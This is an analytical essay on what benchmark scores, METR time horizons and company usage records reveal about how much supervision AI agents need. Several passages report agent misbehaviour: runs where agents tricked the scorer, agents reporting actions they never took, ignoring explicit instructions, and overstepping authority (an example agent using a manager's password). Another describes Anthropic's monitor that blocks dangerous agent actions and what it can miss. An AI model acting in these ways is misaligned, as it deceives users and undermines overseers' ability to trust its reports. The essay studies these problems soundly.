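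Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on Claw-Anything. The 34.5% is probably out of date, since GPT-5.5 passed only 20.3% of CoworkerBench tasks in a single run, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2%. It also doesn't describe GPT-5.5's performance as a personal agent in general. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a related test, GPT-5.5 solved 68.1% of tasks without images or other media at least once in three runs and 44.5% in all three. On tasks with media, it solved 53.3% at least once and 17.8% in all three.

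## From benchmark scores to broad claims

If two tests of a personal assistant's work can give such different results for GPT-5.5, a score on one kind of task is weak evidence about performance on another. People still use such scores to support very general claims in opposite directions.

Some people argue that if an AI agent can finish days of skilled programming, it must be ready for ordinary work such as handling an inbox. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep posting METR's chart of the software tasks that AI can complete. Many of these posts imply, and some state, that models will soon take over the work of a great many office employees.

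Others conclude from failures on easy tasks that models lack understanding in general. They reason that a model that can't count coffee mugs doesn't grasp what it is looking at, so its proofs and programs must be a kind of imitation, and someone has to watch everything it does.

These arguments lead to opposite conclusions but rest on the same assumption, that one ranking of tasks from easy to hard holds for people and models alike. Item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, puts the assumption into a formula. In the simplest version, each test-taker has one ability and each task has one difficulty, and the chance of success p depends only on the difference:

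ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a hard task, and an easy task lies four units lower on this scale. The model would succeed at the easy task 98% of the time. A model with a 50% chance at the easy task would succeed at the hard one 2% of the time. Both inferences assume that people's ranking of tasks by difficulty also holds for models, which is often false. In Humanity's First Exam, the skills that were harder for people tended to be easier for models.

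The argument from easy failures also depends on the assumption that a model that fails at a task lacks the ability to do it. The model might have the ability but not use it.

### Sotala's list of surprising failures

Kaj Sotala makes the argument from failures on easy tasks more carefully than most. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), he collected elementary mistakes by the models of the time. He concluded that the current approach needs a breakthrough to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can deal with new kinds of problems as people can.

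One example is a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid, with six named tiles and three empty squares. Sotala asked models for the fewest moves needed to get from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet pushed a tile into an occupied square, and tiles vanished from its diagrams and came back later. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a tile diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 also gave 30 moves as the minimum, although an online solver found a solution in 15.

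Sotala quotes another user who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy, and once saw the model concede when it was one move from winning. Several GPT and Claude models asked Sotala multiple questions at a time after he had told them to ask exactly one. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an item that was still in its pocket.

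Sotala accepts that developers could train a model to do any of these things, but he worries that they would need to. The models had already learned so much that he would expect them to solve a children's puzzle. To him, their failure suggests that they can handle only what closely resembles their training.

The sliding puzzle is also the best evidence against this reading. When Sotala first asked Claude in general terms how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same tiles as before, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude already had the ability but didn't use it until the general question prompted it to. Sotala says he sees this often.

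If a model lacks the ability, a person has to do the task or check the model's work. If the model has the ability but doesn't use it, a better instruction or a tool may be enough, though someone still has to discover the failure first.

Sotala describes a similar lapse of his own. He understands electricity, but during a power cut he thought he would just play a video game instead. He sees some of Claude's mistakes in fiction the same way: a habitual pattern overrides something the model can state correctly when asked. But if he is right, these mistakes show that models don't reliably use the abilities they have, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws about novelty.

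His most contestable claim is that if later models solved every one of his examples, this would be no evidence at all against his view. Call his hypothesis, that models cannot generalize well enough, H. By the usual rule for updating on evidence,

odds of H after a success = odds of H before × P(success | H) / P(success | not H)

Sotala expects companies to read about his puzzles and train their models on them. Models would then succeed whether or not H is true, so the ratio would be close to 1 and a success would barely change the odds of H. This is a fair point about published puzzles, but it doesn't apply to new puzzles of the same kind that no developer has seen. If a model would solve such a puzzle 20% of the time under H and 80% of the time otherwise, each independent success would cut the odds of H to a quarter of their previous value.

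Results from tests with fresh questions have shifted against Sotala's view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the unpublished variant of "Alice in Wonderland", as Sotala would predict, but Humanity's First Exam finds that rewording makes little difference to the best models. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that strong models have small blind spots which are hard to foresee.

That narrower claim is the one that matters to a user. Sotala was asking whether this kind of AI can ever cope with truly new problems, and sorting an inbox is not one. A model could sort mail almost perfectly, or put one invoice in fifty in the wrong folder, whether or not it has what he thinks is missing.

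### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The argument from hard tasks has more data behind it, most of it from METR. METR's 50% time horizon is probably the most quoted measure of AI progress.

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. In the version of the test that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed, each task typically had about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

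An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

This is the exam formula with the human time t in place of difficulty. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. For GPT-4 it was about four minutes.

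A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The people in METR's tests knew little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time.

METR would not call solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems a thousand-hour task, because it is a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an inbox with 200 messages is a two-minute task done 200 times, even if it fills a working day. A time horizon of several days therefore doesn't show that an agent can get through the inbox without a mistake. To judge that, the owner needs the agent's failure rate on two-minute tasks, which the 50% horizon doesn't provide.

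### The November 2026 update

METR's latest measurements add longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models' 27-hour horizon, at 50% success, applies to tasks with checkable answers.

Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

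Even here the models are improving. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, since there is no program to score them.

Training is a likely reason for the difference. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever scored well. This works best when a program can compute the score. It is much harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction.

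The argument from hard tasks is weakest here, because a lot of ordinary work has no scorer either. No program can decide, for example, whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful. But METR's judgment tasks aren't evidence that models can't write that reply. Designing a useful test of AI is specialist work, and most people without training would fail at it. *CoworkerBench* is a more relevant test of everyday discretion, and the best model did clearly better on it than the professionals.

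### From 50% to 80% to 99%

Hardly anyone would leave work unchecked with an agent that fails half the time, so METR also computes an 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours and 30 minutes, almost two working days of programming, and its 80% horizon at 1 hour and 3 minutes.

That is a ratio of 14. For GPT-4, at four minutes and 37 seconds, the ratio was between six and seven. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a ratio of about five across models. Part of the change may come from the way METR draws the curve, so these ratios may overstate how much further reliability has fallen behind capability.

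In a January post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends of the task range separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which lowers it at the easy end. The computed 80% horizon can therefore fall even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. METR calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought.

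Other curves give noticeably different results. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives. Some lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and some raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the ratio between its two horizons would drop from 14 to about 4.5.

For work that nobody checks, even 80% is far too low. Many people would want at least 99%, and it is tempting to read that value off the curve. From METR's formula,

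50% horizon / horizon at success rate q = 2^(ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

If the 50% horizon is 14 times as long as the 80% horizon, β is about 0.37 and the 99% horizon is some 6,000 times shorter than the 50% one. If the ratio is 5, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter. The table gives the results for both ratios, and for the half-life model, for an agent with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours.

| Assumption | 99% horizon |
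|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure per minute (half-life model) | 13 minutes |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon 5 times shorter | 4 minutes |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon 14 times shorter | 9 seconds |

The same headline figure is thus compatible with either near-perfect work on short tasks or mistakes on almost any task that takes more than a few seconds. The data include too few very short tasks to show which is true. METR expects the true 99% horizon to be growing at a similar rate to the others. That is plausible, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but the growth rate is of limited use without a starting value for the 99% horizon.

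### How literally to take the hours

The 50% horizon is uncertain. After METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the specific number literally. The test had few very long tasks, the human completion times for those were often guesses, and the best models were solving most of the tasks in the test.

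That was the older set of tasks, and the harder tasks in the November update should help. But the human times are still a weak point, because every horizon is expressed in them.

In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in these times matter in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats the average time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a handful of attempts or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more: if METR's testers were all faster or slower than the typical professional by as much as individuals commonly differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The newest horizon, 27 hours, could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

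METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task that many people fail look shorter than it is. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR has probably been underestimating the models in this respect.

None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. This is expected, because an error that stretches all the hours by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grew with task length would, and ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. Apart from that possibility, the claim that models are improving very fast on these tasks is much better supported than any particular number of hours.

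*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable statistical models fit the data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Anyone who extrapolates from the chart to predict when agents will be able to do a year's work is relying on one of these models, and the data give no reason to prefer it to the others.

Nguyen and Fithian question how METR's formula relates human time to difficulty. The formula assumes a straight line, on which each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found this roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where their own curve is flat. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks not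 used to fit it better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used.

Success rates are nearly flat across the range of task lengths that covers most of what people mean by a simple task. A manager who lets an agent do three-minute jobs alone but checks twenty-minute ones is therefore sorting by length when length hardly matters, at least if the work resembles METR's software tasks. Sorting by type of task would probably work better.

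Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks rather well, even where the hours on its axis are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian add that the straight line is not guaranteed to continue beyond tasks of about 30 hours, the longest in the data.

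### Beyond software

All of this concerns software and neighboring fields, where the time a task takes a person predicts fairly well whether an AI will succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work and found that, for questions about videos, the time a person needed had little to do with whether models could answer. In such cases a time horizon has no clear meaning, because there is no task length below which the model is dependable.

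METR saw similar exponential growth in time horizons in most other domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some office task were a hundred times shorter than the 27-hour horizon for software, it would be about 16 minutes.

Even in technical work, agents do much worse on real assignments than on tests. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. The tests are cleaner than the work because they state the goal precisely, supply what the agent needs and involve no other people. METR found early on that agents do worse on messier tasks, and later that they score substantially lower when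 people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic scorer grades it.

A small trial at the research group Epoch AI had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Because Epoch's staff do research, the trial is not evidence about simple chores, but it is evidence that a model can lead the rankings without being ready for all office work.

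### From tasks to jobs

Claims about jobs need a test that covers many occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens and colleagues (2026) had models attempt more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalog of what workers do, and asked people in those occupations to judge the results. The models' work was minimally sufficient without human edits on between half and three quarters of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time a task takes people was a weak predictor of whether the models would succeed.

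Some readers will take these figures to mean that AI can do most office work, and others will notice that between a quarter and half of the results were inadequate. Both readings fit the numbers, but how much supervision is needed depends on whether the user can tell which results are inadequate. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, costs $10 and catches 70% of the inadequate results. The review is worth the money if an inadequate result costs more than $29 when half are inadequate, or more than $57 when a quarter are. Most mistakes in work that takes hours probably cost more than that, so at these success rates, which come from models older than the current ones, nearly everyone should have been checking the results.

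"Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard. An employer who accepts a barely adequate meeting summary may still reject a barely adequate letter to an important client. Jobs also consist of many tasks. If a model had an independent 65% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks, it would succeed at all ten about 1% of the time. A 65% success rate on tasks therefore doesn't mean that 65% of jobs can be done without people.

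The choice of test can affect a score more than the choice of model. Two tests of professional work appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 and gave very different results. In *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. In *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. Both scores come from the same generation of models, so the gap between them has to come mostly from the tests. Models have improved a great deal since, and OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

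GDPval covers 44 occupations. Each task comes with written instructions and the necessary files, and requires work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average. A professional from the same field compares the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. The model has one attempt, receives all the information at the start, and works on an assignment that doesn't change.

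The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product design, architecture, animation and game development. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Many of the projects require several files in specialized formats that have to fit together, and one missing or broken file can make the whole project unacceptable. Models were much better at producing documents than building designs and animations, so a test made of documents gave much higher scores.

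Neither score is an error rate. In GDPval, a report can lose the comparison and still be perfectly usable, or win despite containing a wrong figure that the expert overlooked. The two results also don't contradict each other, since someone who writes reports and someone who designs products could each consult the test that fits their work and correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

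Both kinds of user would have had to check the work, but for one of them it could still have been worthwhile. If the user reviews each result and redoes the bad ones by hand, using the model saves time when

share of usable results × time to do the task by hand > time to review it

If every win or tie counts as usable, the left-hand side is 3.3 hours for the seven-hour tasks in GDPval. An expert who could judge the result in one hour would have saved considerable time, even though the model lost more than half its comparisons. For a typical project in the Remote Labor Index, the left-hand side is 17 minutes, which is hardly enough time to review the files.

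This calculation gives a different result for short tasks. If a task takes two minutes by hand and two minutes to check, reviewing every output saves no time at any success rate, because the model can save at most the two minutes that the check takes. A model can save time on such work only if checking is much quicker than doing the task, or if the user skips most of the checks and accepts the errors that get through.

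## What company usage records show

Whether an agent saves time depends on how often someone has to step in. AI companies are well placed to count these interventions because their own staff use the newest models all day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence from inside the companies is needed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published such evidence in autumn 2026.

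Most of the recorded work is AI research and engineering, and little of it is simple. But the people doing it know the models unusually well and would gain a lot if the models could work unsupervised. If even they keep stepping in, that is a reason to doubt that high benchmark scores make supervision unnecessary.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) measures how coding agents perform on the company's own research. It continues a September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which explains the basic method.

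A task is something a researcher asks an agent to do, and its length is the estimated time a person would need to do it. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An intervention is a point where a person steers the agent. OpenAI uses a model it calls an "agentic classifier" to look for evidence of how each task turned out and label it a success or a failure. The September charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

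EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results for tasks that agents completed without any intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that serves finished models to users.

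In its summary line, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a 75% failure rate for complex coding tasks of the second kind, which includes tasks that succeeded after a person helped. In September OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, at least 35% of tasks succeeded with help, in addition to the 35% that succeeded unaided.

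The unaided figure is more relevant to deciding whether to leave an agent alone, since a task that needed one hint still needed a person to give it, but it is too pessimistic for deciding whether to use the agent at all. EconoTimes also reports a survey in which the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but a tool can easily be worth that much to people who have to steer it.

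Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could greatly skew the reported success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and half of the other 70 succeed. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Tasks with a clear outcome are also likely to be easy to check, such as code that either runs or crashes.

The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. This is plausible because, according to its September post, agents' work on monitoring runs and on technical help grew notably between January and August. If the same happened within the two length bands, agents were getting more of the work they are best at. At the rates above, an agent that does equal amounts of monitoring and serving code succeeds 52%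 of the time. If monitoring grows to four fifths of the work, the same agent succeeds 68% of the time.

Usage records could also understate progress, because as people come to trust agents, they may hand over work they would once have done themselves. OpenAI says that researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks.

### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the internal figures to argue that benchmark-based charts badly overstate what agents can do. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon, then compares that with the task length at which agents inside OpenAI or Google succeed 80% of the time.

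The ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google compare each internal figure with the benchmark estimate for the same model. Naam also makes a comparison with the best models available on September 1, which puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

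Twelve minutes sounds implausibly short next to a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, but the two are compatible. If we treat the two length bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale) and draw METR's curve through the two success rates, we get the following horizons:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success without intervention | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
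| 80% success without intervention | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success is close to Naam's. The table also fits his claim that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success is growing far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. At 50% success, though, the horizon in the table doubles about every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks.

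I trust the 50% row more because it lies close to the data. The 80% row depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks, and METR's own 80% horizons have the same weakness. Counting how often people step in on 15-minute tasks would be much better evidence.

Naam's explanation, that real work is messier than benchmarks, agrees with METR's findings. The size of the gap is more doubtful, and he discusses three objections to it in an addendum.

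Converting an index score into hours can introduce errors, and there is some evidence that it did here. Naam uses 26.7 hours in a comparison at 80% success. In November, METR measured the best public models directly, on newer and harder tasks, and found a horizon of 27 hours at only 50% success. In METR's earlier data, the 50% horizon was between 5 and 14 times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the best models' 80% horizon is between two and five and a half hours, or about 10 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is still a large gap, but the 133 times implied by Naam's figure looks far too high.

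**Anthropic's possible lead.** If Anthropic's models are well ahead, figures from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents do at work. This is a fair objection to the second comparison, which sets the best models from any company against internal results from OpenAI and Google. It doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's models with themselves. Anthropic's own gap could still be much smaller. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published the data that would show this, and he is right that outsiders can't currently tell.

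**Impossible tasks.** A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, for instance because a file no longer exists or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. No agent can succeed at these tasks, and benchmark designers try to remove them. Even a modest share of them has a large effect on the 80% horizon. If a fifth of all requests are impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, at any length of task. Correcting OpenAI's October figures for such a share and redrawing the curve raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44, which would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

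The last objection is a good reason for Naam not to count impossible requests against forecasts of capability, since failing them doesn't show that the model lacks ability. But these tasks should still count in estimates of how much supervision agents need at work, because someone has to find out that the agent didn't do the task, ideally from the agent itself.

The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI estimates at under an hour might take several hours by METR's measure. Together, these corrections could remove most of the gap. Naam is probably right that agents need more help at work than benchmark horizons suggest, but his figures don't establish that the difference is as large as 33-fold.

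The comparison mainly undermines the inference that a model with a long time horizon on benchmarks needs little supervision on simple tasks. Agents whose models have horizons of many hours still need help, or fail, on a good share of much shorter requests from expert users. But a short request at an AI company can involve unfamiliar code and a lot of unstated background, so these results don't imply that one in five 12-minute office chores would go wrong.

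### Steering at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. According to the report, some parts of the work are becoming automated, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

That broad category includes both a developer who redirected the agent once and one who wrote half the change, so the figure can stay high for a long time while the amount of human work drops. A change may also need steering because nobody explained it properly. The experiments on vague instructions showed that better instructions can help an agent as much as several retries.

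The other 12% also doesn't measure how much code went unchecked, because an engineer can read a change, run its tests and approve it without steering the agent or adding a line. In the refund shop, Google's measure would count how often an employee had to correct or take over a case, but not how often an employee looked at one.

OpenAI's and Google's headline numbers also have different units. OpenAI counts requests, which can take a person most of a day, while Google counts code changes, which can be tiny. OpenAI's 46% and Google's 12% therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as independent.

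### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how people at the company do each kind of task, and a separate instance rated how automated the work was on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own).

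"Led" corresponds to AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise, so the 26% covers supervised work. Anthropic found no kind of work at AL5, and more than 90% at the level of collaboration or above.

This makes the estimate a poor guide to how well Claude works alone. The scale measures how work is divided between Claude and people, and doesn't include a success rate. A company could let a model lead work that it often gets wrong, provided people can catch the mistakes easily. Claude also investigated and rated the work itself, using documents that may record finished work better than the corrections made along the way. Small rating errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but part of the rise could come from tasks where Claude's role changed only slightly, but enough to count as leading rather than collaborating.

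Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

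Surveying staff doesn't easily solve this problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of employees about their use of the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

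### Automatic checks on a billion decisions

Anthropic's other measurements are more informative about supervision. According to IT之家, a monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen and blocks or changes dangerous ones. In August the company analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month.

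A second system reviews what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks. People at Anthropic see about 50 of the most serious, or roughly one in 2,000, and software handles the rest.

These records show that a company can run agents all day on a huge scale without a person approving every step, using a monitor to block dangerous actions. But one in 47,000 is not the agents' error rate, because the monitor would normally pass an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment or writes a function that returns the wrong total. Some of the blocked actions may also have been harmless, and nobody knows how many dangerous ones the monitor missed.

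OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. That is about 25 hours of agent work for each eight-hour day, more than a researcher could follow in real time even by doing nothing else. People therefore have to choose which work to watch, and intervention rates partly reflect those choices.

### Success rates among outside users

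Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a regular report on what people do with Claude, which introduced a measure of success in January 2026. Anthropic produces this measure by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts from its chat product and from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software (Anthropic, 2026).

In the public data for one week of February 2026, Claude rated close to 70% of chat conversations as successful, but only about half of API conversations. The different mix of work explains only part of this gap. On 258 kinds of task with detailed data for both products, the success rate was still about 16 percentage points higher for chat.

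Having a person involved may explain some of those 16 points, but not necessarily all of them. In 58% of API conversations, the user hands over the whole task and accepts the result, compared with 33% in the chat product, where people more often ask follow-up questions or correct the answer. An agent that gets no corrections should fail more often.

But other differences could produce the same gap. Tasks in the same category may differ, since "write a summary" may mean summarizing one article in a chat window but a badly scanned contract in a company's automated system. The evidence available to Claude also differs. A chat often ends with the user thanking the model or complaining, while an API transcript may contain a single step of a larger program, with no sign of whether the result was useful. The records can't separate these explanations because nobody randomly assigned the same tasks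 to the two products.

The percentages also don't apply to current models or to simple tasks in particular, because they come from models several generations old and cover everything from spelling questions to long programming jobs. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed its methods, saying that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It now labels what each conversation produces and reports API use separately from use of chat and Cowork, its agent for office work.

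Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people shared work with Claude Code in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

It is hard to infer trust or reliability from how often people step in. An expert may rarely intervene because one precise instruction was enough for the agent to work alone for an hour, while a beginner may intervene just as rarely because they don't know what to look for. Both could be using the same model on the same kind of program and end up with very different numbers of errors.

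A model labeled these sessions too, and Anthropic compared some of its labels with automatic logs. Anthropic reports that the logs showed changed code in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the model can tell what kind of work a session contained, but a log of changed lines doesn't show whether the new code did what the user wanted.

### Errors that nobody notices

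Suppose the refund shop keeps a similar log and counts a case as a success if no employee stepped in. Employees sometimes step in when the agent was doing fine, and they sometimes miss a mistake. If p is the share of cases the agent would get right alone, a is the share of those in which an employee intervenes needlessly, and d is the share of wrong cases that an employee notices, then

recorded success rate = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

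If an agent is right 90% of the time, and employees interrupt 5% of its good work and notice 60% of its mistakes, its recorded success rate is 89.5%. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets the same rate if employees never interrupt its good work and notice 35% of its mistakes. The second agent makes three times as many mistakes, and nearly two thirds of them reach customers.

Employees can also become less attentive while the agent's performance stays the same. If those watching the second agent grow tired and notice only 10% of its mistakes, its recorded success rate rises to 97%. A manager reading the log would see steady improvement and might reasonably decide to check less.

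OpenAI's method partly avoids this problem because its classifier looks for the actual outcome instead of treating silence as success. That helps only as far as the classifier finds mistakes the researcher missed. It can't find them if the transcript shows only that the agent gave a confident report and the researcher moved on to the next task.

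## What users report and what accidents show

A user who discovers that an agent's confident report was false may write about it online. These posts can reveal mistakes that a company's logs would record as successes. But people rarely post about an agent that sorted their inbox without problems, so the posts are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Finishing the task in the wrong way

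For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts made between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, many of them devoted to coding. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, looked for cases where an agent acted on a user's behalf in a way the user didn't expect or want. They excluded outages, general complaints and cases where the agent couldn't solve the problem.

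GPT-5.1 sorted the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one such failure, with 6,623 failures in total. Compared with human labels on 95 posts, it was correct about 95% of the time when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found.

The researchers divided the failures into 23 types. The most common were continuing without making progress (15.4% of reported failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected plan (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%). One user, for instance, found that an agent had left out part of the work in one of the 15 files it claimed to have updated.

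The study's central point is that an agent can finish a task and still fail the person who assigned it. One user wanted only advice on a document, but the agent began rewriting it. Similarly, the refund agent could pay back the right $40 but use a manager's password to get past a limit. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and others that found users often regretted an agent overstepping its authority, even when the final result counted as a success.

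Two people can watch the same run and disagree about whether it needed supervision, because one cares only about the result and the other also cares how the agent got there.

### What users remember

In July and August 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. Each first described from memory a time when an agent had let them down. They then read short scenarios for five of the 23 types of failure and said whether they had experienced each one.

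The group recalled only 14 of the types unaided. When they read the scenarios, at least one person recognized each type. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apologies, 13 had experienced them, but nobody had mentioned them unprompted.

Neither the memories nor the Reddit counts were clearly related to the share of users who had experienced each type of failure (the correlations were −0.06 and 0.03). The 15.4% for agents that run on without progress therefore doesn't show how common that failure is. The survey shares don't measure failure rates either, because someone who met a failure once in 5,000 tasks and someone who meets it every day would both say they had experienced it. Also, only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

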